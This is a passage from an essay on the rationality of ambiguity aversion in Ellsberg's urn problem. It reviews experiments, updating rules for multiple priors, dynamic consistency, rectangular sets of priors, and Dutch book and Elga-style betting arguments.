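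In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for and against both Allais's and Ellsberg's choices. In the Allais problem, which has known odds, 29 people made hypothetical choices, and most commonly they still broke the sure-thing principle after reading the case for the principle. A later repetition of the Allais test used real payments and 147 people, each of whom read an argument against their own first choices. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 switched to obeying it, but 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to breaking it, so the number of violations barely changed, from 60 to 61. The violations became more systematic, with 50 of the 61 now following the pattern that Allais had defended.

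In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a result more favourable to Savage, also with known odds. They asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, then showed them where their choices broke those axioms. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) report in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* that 47% of the people with such conflicts changed their choices and 13% gave up the axiom. For the sure-thing principle alone, the figures were 34% and 16%, so about half left the conflict unresolved. The result may differ from Slovic and Tversky's partly because Nielsen and Rehbeck presented the axioms as general rules, without an argument about the particular choice.

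Kuzmics and colleagues studied bets with unknown odds. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 balls that were green or yellow in an unknown proportion. People could bet on white, green or yellow, and won 10 dollars if they bet on the right colour. A Bayesian never bets on white, because either green or yellow must be at least 50% likely, and white is only 49% likely. Some people could also let a coin toss after the draw choose between green and yellow. This bet has a 50% chance of winning whatever the box holds, so white is a worse bet for an ambiguity-averse agent too.

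Before choosing, some people watched videos about tossing a real or imaginary coin. One video explained why the coin gives a 50% chance. The other pointed out that, once the coin has landed, the person holds a bet with unknown odds. The table shows how many people bet on white.

| Videos | No coin bet on offer | Coin bet on offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% (26 of 58) | 37% (20 of 54) |
| For the coin only | 27% (12 of 44) | 29% (14 of 48) |
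| Against the coin only | not tested | 41% (18 of 44) |
| Both | 58% (35 of 60) | 23% (13 of 56) |

Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that reflection moves people towards the choices that models of ambiguity aversion allow. After both videos, more people bet on white when that is consistent with these models, and fewer when it is not. This only weakly supports the normative claim. The rise from 45% to 58% could easily be chance (p = 0.142 for a change in choices). The video in favour of the coin, shown alone, lowered the share betting on white to 27%, so the conclusion depends on treating the two videos together as the fair analysis. Each person chose only once, after any videos, so the experiment compares different people and does not record anyone changing their mind. Where no coin bet was on offer, 17% of people said the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3% where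 one was.

The models of ambiguity aversion don't account for everyone either. Even after both videos, 23% of those offered the coin bet chose white, which was worse for them on either theory. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022), 18 of 27 people made an Ellsberg-style choice that the main models also rule out. Group discussion seems to help the Bayesian side, since several experiments that Kuzmics and colleagues review found that it generally made choices more neutral towards ambiguity.

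People also start from very different preferences. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 154 people divided budgets among three assets, each of which paid out in one state. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions, as in the urn. The paper scored how well each person's choices fitted a theory, with 0.9 meaning that shrinking every budget by 10% would remove all conflicts with it. For expected utility with equal probabilities, 28.6% of people scored above 0.9. For a broad class of rules that allow several priors, 68.2% did, though a looser class always fits at least as well. Choices fitted expected utility about as well as they did in a matching experiment with known odds. The experiment did not ask people to reconsider their choices, so these results describe their preferences before any no-regret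 test.

The experiments do not show the general change of mind that Raiffa expected from better teaching, but they also give little evidence of a settled conviction in favour of f1 and f4. The larger tests of the sure-thing principle used known odds, and the videos about unknown odds explained the coin argument, which is a different objection from the sure-thing argument. Slovic and Tversky presented the sure-thing argument to people who made Ellsberg's choices, but their study was small and had no real stakes.

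### Whether chances are part of the outcome

Someone who still chooses f1 and f4 after hearing the objection may accept the sure-thing principle but describe the outcomes differently. The philosopher Richard Bradley defends this possibility in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* (2016). He argues that objective chances can matter to an agent in themselves, and that an extra chance of winning may be worth less to someone who already has a good chance. Bayesian theory can allow for such preferences because it does not restrict what people care about.

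Suppose that the agent thinks the urn equally likely to hold no red balls or 60, and values a chance *p* of the prize at 10√*p*. The bet on black (f1) gives a chance of 1/3 in either case and is worth 5.77, while the bet on red gives a chance of 0 or 2/3 and is worth 4.08 on average. The bet on red or yellow (f4) gives a chance of 2/3 in either case and is worth 8.16, while the bet on black or yellow gives a chance of 1 or 1/3 and is worth 7.89 on average. The agent therefore chooses f1 and f4, even though it assigns one probability to each composition of the urn and maximizes an average. The proof that these choices are inconsistent fails because it treats every loss on yellow as the same outcome, whereas for this agent losing after a 1/3 chance differs from losing after no chance.

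The calculation is the same as in the smooth model with a square root, but here the square root describes what the agent wants, and the agent follows the ordinary Bayesian decision rule. The agent has to give up the assumption that a known 1/3 chance of 10 units is worth 3.33. It also has to specify which chance counts, because if someone tossed a fair coin to decide between the two compositions, the chance of red was 1/3 before the toss and is 0 or 2/3 afterwards.

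A Bayesian may worry that if outcomes can include anything about the agent's situation, the axioms no longer rule out much. But some concern for chances is easy to understand. If two patients need the same kidney, many people think tossing a coin is fairer than giving the kidney to one of them outright. Nobody is treated unfairly in the urn example, so it is less clear why a chance there should be worth anything beyond the prize it may bring. Bradley shows that choosing f1 and f4 can be consistent with Bayesian theory, but the agent still has to explain why it cares about chances in this way.

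### A habit suited to rigged odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people make Ellsberg's choices because they assume that unknown odds are bad, a habit that they misapply to experiments where nobody can rig the odds. The habit makes sense when betting on a horse or buying a used car, because the other party often knows more and may be able to influence the result.

This explains the choices better than ordinary suspicion does, because an opponent who fills the urn after hearing the bet can choose the worst contents for either f2 or f3. Maxmin with the full set of priors correctly values bets against this opponent, so a habit formed in such games would lead people to choose both f1 and f4.

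Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite Halevy's 2007 experiment as support. Of the people who correctly combined known odds that came in stages, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, and of those who did not, 95% were averse to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein take this to mean that people who understand probability better also see more easily when the habit doesn't apply. Kuzmics and colleagues note that a 2015 study by Mohammed Abdellaoui and others found a much weaker association.

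Binmore and colleagues took special care to allay suspicion, using decks of cards instead of an urn. They varied the known share of red cards to find where each person became indifferent between the bets. To their surprise, treating the unknown colours as equally likely predicted choices much better than maxmin or the other rules they tried. Ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. This fits the rigged-odds explanation, but their method also differed from the usual one in other ways, so we cannot conclude that trust made the difference.

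In the experiment with green and yellow balls, the researchers had filled the unknown box beforehand, and people could bet on either colour. No mixture could have made both bets bad, yet 45% chose white. A reasonable belief that the box was rigged therefore can't explain those choices, though a mistaken habit still could.

Knowing where a preference comes from does not settle whether it is justified. Gilboa and colleagues also discuss a health official deciding on a new vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, with unknown probabilities. The virus does not adjust to the official's decision, but the official still lacks grounds for a precise probability. The rigged-odds explanation does not address that lack of grounds. It is more persuasive for the urn, where an even-handed probability is easy to find. Once the agent is sure that nobody can rig the draw, defenders of f1 and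 f4 have to say what the caution protects against.

### What the models are for

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that economists leave unclear whether models of ambiguity aversion describe rational people or people making mistakes. If the people are making mistakes, it is odd to assume that they calculate their investments perfectly. If they are rational, economists have to accept everything the models imply, including behaviour over time that Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider absurd.

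Sujoy Mukerji, one of the economists who developed the smooth model, replied in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling* (2009) that the foundations are not too flawed for use in economics. A 1997 paper of his suggests one such use. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe it, the paper traces ambiguity to states that matter to the agent but are missing from the model. Such models could represent people who know that they have not thought of everything. That is a good reason for economists to use them, but it does little to justify choosing f1 and f4, since the list of colours in the urn is complete.

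In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) concedes more to the critics, agreeing that the usual models fail to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational responses to missing probabilities. Weakening an axiom permits these choices, but it equally permits those of someone who merely dislikes one source of risk. He proposes that an agent with several reasonable priors should look for robust choices, which it can endorse without arbitrarily favouring one of those priors.

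Nehring's example is Pascal's wager with many rival gods. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. A religious life is worth 9 if its own god exists, −11 if another does and −1 if none does. A faith is therefore better than a secular life only if its god has a probability above 5%. If more than 20 faiths have equally good evidence, they cannot all pass this threshold, and choosing one would mean favouring its god for no reason. Picking one of *m* faiths at random is worth −11 + 20/*m* on average if a god exists, which is worse than the secular life's −10 when *m* is more than 20. It is also worse if no god exists. He concludes that the agent should choose the secular life.

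If an agent is free to bet on any single colour in the urn, similar reasoning supports black only when betting on it does not lower the chance of winning. Choosing between red and yellow by coin toss gives 30 winning balls on average, whatever the proportion of red to yellow. If the urn held 31 black balls, black would be better than the coin in every case. With 30 the two are equal, and with 29 the coin is better. This robustness argument therefore does not justify the people who, by Ellsberg's account, still preferred black with one black ball removed.

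The argument also depends on which options are available, since the rival faiths made choosing any one of them arbitrary. Nehring accepts that robust choices can therefore violate the usual rules of consistency across sets of options. An agent that keeps those rules and gives up independence instead ends up with a form of maxmin, which he calls only "semi-rational". He is less troubled by the critics' examples of sequential decisions. He suggests that if ambiguity aversion is rational, the difficulty of planning under ambiguity may be real, and people may have to get used to it.

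## Plans that change when information arrives

Nehring suspected that planning under ambiguity may simply be difficult. The difficulty appears when the agent learns something about the draw before betting. Suppose someone draws a ball from the urn and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent gets a prize of either 10 or 0, fixed in advance. If it is not, the agent bets on black or red and wins 10 if the ball is that colour.

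When yellow pays 10, a plan to bet on black wins on black and yellow, like f3, and a plan to bet on red wins on red and yellow, like f4. When yellow pays 0, the plan to bet on black matches f1 and the plan to bet on red matches f2. The announcement gives the agent no useful information, because the choice between black and red only matters if the ball is not yellow. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) point out in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* that preferences over the plans should therefore be the same as in Ellsberg's original problem. Someone who prefers f1 to f2 and f4 to f3 should plan to bet on black if yellow pays 0 and on red if yellow pays 10.

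### The switch from red to black

What the agent does after the announcement depends on how it revises its set of priors. The most common method, prior-by-prior updating, applies Bayes's rule to each prior separately and keeps all the results. If the urn holds *r* red balls, 30 + *r* balls are not yellow and 30 of those are black, so the probability of black given that the ball is not yellow is 30/(30 + *r*). With the full set of priors, this runs from 1/3, if there are 60 red balls, to 1, if there are none. The probability of red runs from 0 to 2/3.

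| Lowest expected utility | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement, yellow pays 0 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Before the announcement, yellow pays 10 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| After learning "not yellow", whatever yellow paid | 3.33 | 0 |

When yellow pays 10, a maxmin agent plans to bet on red, because the worst-case expected payoff is 20/3 for red and 10/3 for black. Red and yellow together make up exactly 60 balls, so the prize on yellow offsets the uncertainty about the number of red balls. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent loses that offset and switches to black, because a bet on red might now have no chance of winning.

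A maxmin agent with a less extreme set of priors also switches. If it is sure that the urn holds 20 to 40 red balls, it plans to bet on red, because it values that plan at 6.67 and the plan to bet on black at 5.56. After the announcement, it values black at 4.29 and red at 4. The square-root agent, which doesn't use maxmin, switches too. If it thinks the urn holds either no red balls or 60, it values the plan to bet on red at 6.67 and the plan to bet on black at 6.22. Learning "not yellow" makes the urn with 60 red balls three times as likely as the other, but the agent then values black at 4.67 and red at 3.75. By contrast, a Bayesian who thinks red and yellow equally likely is indifferent between black and red both before and after the announcement.

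Prior-by-prior updating has other faults, which might suggest that the updating rule is to blame. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.25 and 0.75. Each prior in the set fixes one chance of heads and treats the tosses as independent, so after 100 tosses the agent's range for the next one is still 0.25 to 0.75, whatever the results. The paper's alternative gives each prior a weight, multiplies the weight by the probability that the prior gave to what happened, and rescales so that the largest weight is 1. If the weights start equal and 70 of 100 tosses land heads, the prior for a fair coin ends up with a weight of about 0.0003.

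A better learning rule does not remove the conflict in the urn. Under maximum likelihood updating, for example, the agent keeps only the priors that gave the highest probability to what it has learned. It has learned that the ball is not yellow, which was most likely if the urn holds 60 red balls, so it keeps only that prior and values a bet on red at 6.67 and a bet on black at 3.33. It now carries out its plan when yellow pays 10. But when yellow pays 0, it switches to red after planning to bet on black.

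### Why the conflict is general

Dynamic consistency is the willingness to carry out, at each later point, the plan that was best at the start. Consequentialism here means judging the remaining options only by what can still happen. After learning "not yellow", the agent faces the same bets for the same prizes whether yellow would have paid 10 or 0, so a consequentialist must make the same bet in both cases. But for someone who prefers f1 to f2 and f4 to f3, the best plan is to bet on red if yellow would have paid 0 and on black if it would have paid 10. No updating rule can therefore make someone with these preferences both dynamically consistent and consequentialist.

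A theory can combine any two of unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency, but not all three. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, describes this as essentially a folk theorem, a result that specialists have long known. The result also assumes that the agent cares only about which act a plan produces, not about when it learns things or makes its choices. Siniscalchi notes that this assumption is substantive, though common in economics.

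Expected utility has both dynamic properties because it satisfies the sure-thing principle. Savage defined a preference between two acts given an event by making the acts pay the same outside the event and asking which one the agent prefers. This definition works only if the preference doesn't depend on what the acts pay outside the event, which is what the principle requires. The conflict therefore gives Bayesians a further argument for the principle. Their original argument asked the agent to imagine the yellow and non-yellow cases separately. Here the agent actually learns which case holds, and an agent who rejected the principle changes its mind.

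Bewley's agent, who prefers one act to another only if it is better under every prior, avoids the conflict. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, report a proof that such preferences are dynamically consistent and consequentialist if the agent updates prior by prior. In the urn, the agent cannot rank the bets on black and red before or after the announcement, so it has no preference to reverse. The conflict arises when the agent uses the worst case to choose between acts it cannot otherwise rank. Bastianello and colleagues think this matters for the two senses of rationality described earlier, because a choice the agent knows it will regret is hard to call subjectively rational.

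### What the change of mind costs

An agent who does not foresee the switch can end up with less than it could have had in every state. Suppose yellow pays 10, and the agent can either take f3 at once or pay 0.1 to choose its bet after the announcement. It plans to bet on red, so it values the second option at 6.57 and f3 at 3.33, and it pays. If the ball is not yellow, it then bets on black. It therefore gets 9.9 on black or yellow and loses 0.1 on red, whereas f3 would have given it 10 on black or yellow and 0 on red. It would make the same choice at any fee below 3.33. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who gave this example, say that nobody should call such a choice rational, and Siniscalchi agrees. The agent loses here through its own plans, so the example does not settle whether an outside bookmaker could arrange such losses.

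An agent who foresees the switch avoids this loss but may refuse free information. Suppose it can bet before or after the announcement, with yellow paying 10 either way. If it bets before, it can choose red and get f4, worth 6.67. If it waits, it knows it will choose black and get f3, worth 3.33. It would therefore pay up to 3.33 to bet without hearing whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange in a theory about missing information, since one would expect evidence to be at least as valuable when the odds are unknown as when they are known.

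A third agent keeps to its plan. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, yellow pays 10 if the agent first invests an amount *S*, and nothing otherwise. The agent then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red. Without investing, its best plan is to bet on black, which is worth 10/3. If it invests, its best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 20/3 − *S*. When *S* is 3, investing is worth 11/3, so the agent invests and later bets on red. When *S* is above 10/3, it does not invest and later bets on black.

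By the time this agent bets, it cannot recover the cost of investing, and yellow is impossible. Investing has changed its possible payoffs from 10 and 0 to 7 and −3, whichever colour it bets on, yet it now prefers the other colour. Economics students learn to ignore sunk costs, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the agent should be embarrassed that it doesn't.

Siniscalchi replies that the cost has no direct effect on the later bet. It only determines whether investing is worthwhile, and the bets would differ in the same way if investing were free. If the agent had to pay 3 without getting a prize on yellow, it would still bet on black. Its bet changes because of the prize it would have won on yellow. This makes the example less like an ordinary sunk-cost error, but the agent still lets its choice depend on a prize it knows it cannot win.

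### Rectangular sets of priors

One repair keeps both dynamic properties but restricts the set of priors. In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that an agent who uses maxmin at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is "rectangular" and it updates prior by prior. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by combining one prior's probability of "not yellow" with another prior's probability of black once yellow is ruled out.

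The set of priors for the urn fails this test. The probability of "not yellow" is (30 + *r*)/90, and the probability of black given "not yellow" is 30/(30 + *r*). Each can be anything from 1/3 to 1, but the same number *r* determines both, and their product is always 1/3. A rectangular set must let them vary independently. Combining the lowest values gives black a probability of 1/9, and combining the highest gives it 1. Bastianello and colleagues work out this enlarged set for Ellsberg's urn.

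| Lowest expected utility before the announcement | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original priors, 30 black balls | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Enlarged set, probability of black from 1/9 to 1 | 1.11 | 0 | 3.33 | 0 |

With the enlarged set, the agent plans to bet on black whether yellow pays 10 or 0, and it keeps to this plan. But it now prefers f3 to f4, so it no longer shows the Ellsberg pattern. It also disregards the one thing it knew about the proportions, that 30 of the 90 balls are black, because the enlarged set includes probabilities for black as low as 1/9 (10 balls) and as high as 1 (all 90). The agent even prefers f1, which wins on the 30 black balls, to f4, which wins on the other 60.

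Bastianello and colleagues defend enlarging the set of priors by comparing it to a panel of experts. If the experts disagree, there is no objective way to choose the best one, so it can be prudent to add experts who combine one member's view of what the news will be with another's view of what would follow. They attribute the preference for f1 over f4 to the extra ambiguity that the announcement brings. Adding such experts might be reasonable for a panel of climate scientists, whose views on successive questions may rest on separate evidence. But in the urn example, all the original experts correctly believe that 30 balls are black, and the added experts are wrong about that number.

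A rectangular set describes some problems well. Suppose one device decides whether the ball is yellow, another decides between black and red if it is not, and the agent has no evidence linking their unknown chances. Every combination of those chances is then possible, and the enlarged set discards none of the agent's information. Epstein and Schneider show that an agent can start with any beliefs about each next step and build a unique rectangular set from them. They accept that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but point out that a theory without it needs a further account of how the agent's earlier and later preferences together produce behaviour. Halpern and Leung, however, say that rectangularity often fails in practice.

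Whether a set of priors is rectangular also depends on what the agent expects to learn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the original set for the urn is rectangular if the announcement is whether the ball is black, but not if it is whether the ball is yellow or whether it is red. They object to theories that cover only announcements of the first kind, because a rational agent needs to know what to do with any information it gets. Enlarging the set meets this objection, but then the agent's present beliefs about the urn depend on which announcement will be made later.

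Bastianello and colleagues quote an alternative view from Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who find dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. On this view, the agent may change its mind about a bet on red that depends on an unknown proportion, and need not enlarge its set of priors to prevent this. It would still have to deal with the disadvantages of changing its mind.

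In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find that the smooth model, too, can satisfy consequentialism and dynamic consistency together only under a condition similar in spirit to rectangularity.

In games, a set that is rectangular for one player may not be rectangular for another. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, begin with a player who is almost sure that an opponent will choose R, but allows a small probability ε that the opponent does anything else. The opponent's other moves are L and O, and O ends the game before the player acts. The player can choose M or N:

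| Player's payoff | Opponent chooses L | Opponent chooses R | Opponent chooses O |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 101 | −1 |
| N | 101 | 100 | −1 |

Before the game, the worst case is O whatever the player plans, so the player plans to choose M for certain because it does better against R. If the player's turn comes, O is no longer possible, and the worst case for M becomes L. When ε is above 1/102, the player then wants to choose M with a probability of only 1/102.

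A rectangular set of beliefs about the opponent would remove this conflict. Aryal and Stauber then add a third player who shares those beliefs but learns different things during the game. They show that no such set can guarantee consistency for everyone if the players must agree about the opponent and treat one another's moves as independent. An analyst who wants consistency in every such game has to let the players' beliefs differ. The alternatives are to study only certain games, or to accept the inconsistency and assume that players plan around it.

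### Updating that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the Ellsberg preferences and dynamic consistency but give up consequentialism. Their agent first finds the best plan. When information arrives, it applies Bayes's rule only to priors that will not lead it to abandon that plan. If yellow pays 10, the agent planned to bet on red, so it can drop every prior on which the urn has fewer than 15 red balls. The probability of red given "not yellow" is then at least 1/3, which makes a bet on red worth 3.33, the same as a bet on black, so the agent has no reason to switch. If yellow pays 0, the agent planned to bet on black and can keep all its priors.

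The agent therefore thinks the probability of red is between 1/3 and 2/3 in one case and between 0 and 2/3 in the other, although it has learned the same thing about the ball. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent is distorting its beliefs to fit a decision it has already made. It has to know its choice before it can update its beliefs, whereas an agent normally uses its beliefs to choose. They add that the agent gets no advice from the updating rule beyond "form the best plan and stick to it". A Bayesian can wait to see what happens and work out what to do in that case alone, but this agent must work out a complete plan in advance, which can be much harder when many things might happen.

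Hanany and Klibanoff anticipate the complaint about beliefs. They argue that once an agent's preferences depend on how outcomes in different states combine, consistent updating must respect those combinations. They also show that this dependence is unavoidable. If the priors give red a probability between 1/4 and 5/12, the agent could carry out both plans with a single updated belief, that black and red are equally likely. Suppose the agent also has a third option, which pays a sure 5.28 if the ball is not yellow. Its best plans are still to bet on black when yellow pays 0 and on red when yellow pays 10. But after the announcement, the agent must give black a probability of at least 19/36 to prefer black to the sure amount, and must give black at most 17/36 to prefer red, so no single set of beliefs supports both plans.

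Siniscalchi does not accept that this agent is irrational, since the approach is meant to let past plans influence later preferences. He objects instead that the payoff on yellow can affect how much ambiguity remains after the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Suppose the agent knows that the urn holds 30 black balls and at most 30 red ones. If yellow pays 0, the agent plans to bet on black and can keep every prior, so after "not yellow" the probability of black is anywhere from 1/2 to 1. If yellow pays 10, betting on red is one of two equally good plans. An agent who adopts that plan can keep only the prior with exactly 30 red balls, which gives black a probability of 1/2. Raising the limit on red balls slightly above 30 makes betting on red the only best plan and still leaves almost no ambiguity.

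The same announcement thus leaves the agent with a wide range of probabilities in one case and a single probability in the other. Ellsberg defined ambiguity by the amount and quality of the agent's information, which are the same in both cases. Siniscalchi adds that this problem arises only with ambiguity. If an agent has a single probability for each event but does not maximize expected utility, its later preferences can depend on the past without any change in which events it thinks more likely.

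This objection seems to me stronger against the updating than against the behaviour. Someone could stick to a plan to bet on red because the whole plan was the best one available, while admitting that the bet now looks worse on its own. They would not need to pretend they had learned that there were at least 15 red balls. But they would still have to explain why a plan made with less information should bind them, when the only possible outcomes now are winning or losing on red.

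Hanany and Klibanoff extended their approach to the smooth and variational models in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2009). Economists also still analyze problems from the standpoint before any information arrives. In *Ambiguous persuasion* (2025), for example, Cheng formulates the problem of persuasion under ambiguity this way.

### Planning around later choices

Siniscalchi favours consistent planning, an approach that the economist Robert Strotz developed in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. The agent keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency. It predicts what it will choose after each piece of news, treats those choices as fixed, and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. It never pays for an option that it will misuse, so it avoids the dominated outcome. It can also have any attitude to ambiguity and any set of priors. However, it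 sometimes refuses free information or pays to restrict its own later choices.

Siniscalchi denies that this amounts to an aversion to information. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, an agent that bets before the announcement has less information but can make sure that it bets on red. Its choice shows only that it values securing that bet more than having the information. In the same way, someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2 need not enjoy risk, since the gamble also has a higher average payoff. To test whether the agent dislikes information as such, we would have to offer it the same plan with and without the announcement, and it would be indifferent.

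He also argues that information can never hurt an agent who can commit to a plan, because the agent can always commit to ignoring what it learns. In a variant of the example where information is useful, an agent without it can bet on "black or yellow", worth 3.33, or on red alone, worth 0. If the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow, it can bet on yellow when it is and choose between black and red when it is not. An agent who could commit would plan to bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on red otherwise, which is worth 6.67. An agent who cannot commit knows that it will choose black over red after learning "not yellow", so it still ends up with 3.33, and the loss from being unable to commit exactly cancels the value of the information.

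Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already considered a defence based on commitment. They accept that committing oneself can be rational in a game, where it may change what an opponent does. They also accept that a smoker can rationally throw away their cigarettes, because the smoker cannot reason the craving away. But they argue that an agent devises its own method of handling uncertainty to help it think, so it should change the method if it leads the agent to pay to avoid information.

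Siniscalchi answers that the agent has already had this chance, because Al-Najjar and Weinstein adopt the no-regret test, which means we should let the agent reconsider for as long as it likes before we study its preferences. If it still prefers red in advance and black after the announcement, he argues, critics who call this irrational are only expressing their own taste for dynamic consistency. He also sees no objective difference between an urge to smoke and a preference for black over red, since both come from processes in the brain.

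This reply shows that an ambiguity-averse agent can act coherently on preferences that conflict over time, but it does less to show that anyone should have such preferences. If we assume that the agent has already reflected on them and kept them, the no-regret test cannot count for or against them. We do not know whether people would keep them after working through the example, so Siniscalchi ends by calling for experiments on choices over time. The comparison with smoking also leaves out an important difference. The smoker fears a desire that they would rather not have, while the agent in the urn example wants the same prize throughout and has learned only a true fact about the ball.

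The agent has a reason to switch, because the prize on yellow no longer protects it against the unknown number of red balls. But it knew from the start that this protection would disappear in exactly the case where its bet mattered. In their rejoinder, Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with starting a debate of lasting value about how agents should form beliefs. An agent could take that question seriously and still conclude that preferring f1 and f4 is the wrong response.

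## Whether ambiguity-averse agents can be exploited

An agent that fails to foresee its own change of mind can end up with less in every state, even if nobody exploits it. Critics also argue that other people can exploit ambiguity aversion. They claim that a bookmaker can sell an ambiguity-averse agent bets that together guarantee a loss, that the agent turns down guaranteed gains, and that it earns less on average than a Bayesian. Each claim needs its own argument, because one can be true of an agent when the others are not.

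### Guaranteed losses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Gilboa and Marinacci trace the argument from Dutch books to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1931. Ramsey and de Finetti measured an agent's degrees of belief by its willingness to bet, and held that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will bet inconsistently.

A maxmin agent that is sure the urn holds 20 to 40 red balls values a ticket that pays 10 on red at 2.22, one that pays 10 on yellow at 2.22, and one that pays 10 on either colour at 6.67. If the agent will buy or sell any ticket at its own valuation, a bookmaker can buy the red and yellow tickets from it for 4.44 in total and sell it the combined ticket for 6.67. The payouts cancel whatever colour is drawn, so the agent loses 2.22.

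The argument's weak point is its assumption that the agent buys and sells at one price. The agent would pay at most 2.22 for the red ticket, because the worst case for a buyer is an urn with 20 red balls. The worst case for a seller is 40 red balls, so the agent would not sell the ticket for less than 4.44. The bookmaker would therefore have to pay the agent at least 8.89 for the two separate tickets, and would get back only 6.67 by selling it the combined one.

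In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley built a theory of probability on two prices that an agent has for a ticket. The lower prevision is the highest price at which the agent will buy the ticket, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which it will sell. For a maxmin agent, these are the ticket's lowest and highest expected values over the agent's set of priors. A Bayesian has only one prior, so the two prices are equal, and the Dutch book argument relies on the assumption that they are equal for every agent.

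With separate prices, no collection of bets can guarantee the agent a loss. If it starts from a sure position, it accepts a bet only if the expected value is at least zero under every prior in its set. The sum of several such bets also has an expected value of at least zero under every prior, so it can't be a sure loss, which would have a negative expected value under all of them. A similar proof covers the smooth model, because an agent with a concave φ accepts only bets whose expected value is at least zero under its averaged probabilities. Both proofs assume that the agent learns nothing between bets.

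### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that the gap between the two prices has a cost, and uses this against the view that rational agents can have a range of probabilities. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers the agent bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B. The agent knows in advance that both are coming, learns nothing about the weather in between, and cares only about money. Suppose its evidence allows any probability for H from 0.1 to 0.8.

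| Bets accepted | If H | If not H | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If *p* is the probability of rain, A is worth 15 − 25*p* and B is worth 25*p* − 10. A maxmin agent that judges each bet on its own refuses both, giving up the guaranteed gain of 5 from accepting both. A Bayesian accepts A if *p* is below 0.6 and B if *p* is above 0.4, so always accepts at least one. The maxmin agent refuses because of the same buying and selling prices that protect it from a Dutch book. It would pay at most 2.5 for a ticket that pays 25 if it rains, and would want at least 20 to sell one. Accepting A amounts to selling that ticket for 15, and accepting B amounts to buying it for 10.

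Elga holds that no perfectly rational agent in this position refuses both bets, though he admits that he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees. He then looks for a rule that would let an agent keep its range of probabilities without refusing both bets. The agent could act on the midpoint, 0.45, and accept both. But it would then value a ticket that pays 100 on rain at exactly 45, which is odd if its evidence is too thin to support an exact probability. Or the agent could narrow its range to fit its past choices. Refusing A would leave it with probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, so it would accept B. But an agent could then become more confident just by acting, as if someone unsure about the weather could become confident of rain by putting on a poncho.

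The obvious reply is that the agent should treat the two bets as one choice among four plans. Accepting both bets beats accepting neither in every case, so a rational agent can rule out accepting neither. A reader called Evan made this argument in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. The person who had posted the paper answered with objections written by the AI model Claude. One was that the bets come in sequence, so something still has to make the agent accept B once it has refused A.

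Elga's paper supports this objection with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Once Sally has refused A, accepting or refusing B has the same consequences as if nobody had offered her A. So if she may refuse B when it is offered alone, she may also refuse it now. An earlier plan to accept B gives her no reason to do so unless she minds breaking plans. This is a problem for Bewley's agent, which leaves many acts unranked. It can plan to take only B, refuse A, and then be unable to rank taking B against taking neither bet. By the rule of inertia it then refuses B as well, although it knew from the start that taking both bets was better than taking neither.

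Consistent planning keeps the maxmin agent from refusing both bets, without any need for commitment. If the agent has accepted A, it will accept B, because doing so raises its worst case from −5 to a sure 5. If it has refused A, it will refuse B as well. It can foresee this, so it compares a sure 5 with 0 and accepts A. Sally's case is no objection, because this agent refuses B after refusing A, just as it would if B came alone. It accepts B after accepting A because B then offsets a bet it already holds. A Bayesian who values money in proportion to its amount would value B equally in both cases. The maxmin agent treats them differently because of the same taste for hedging that made it reject independence, so Elga's example gives no new reason to doubt that taste.

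This defence works only if the agent knows about B when it decides whether to accept A. If it learns about B after refusing A, it refuses both. A Bayesian never refuses both, even if it judges each bet separately. An ambiguity-averse agent therefore has to keep track of everything it holds or may soon be offered, even when its utility is linear in money.

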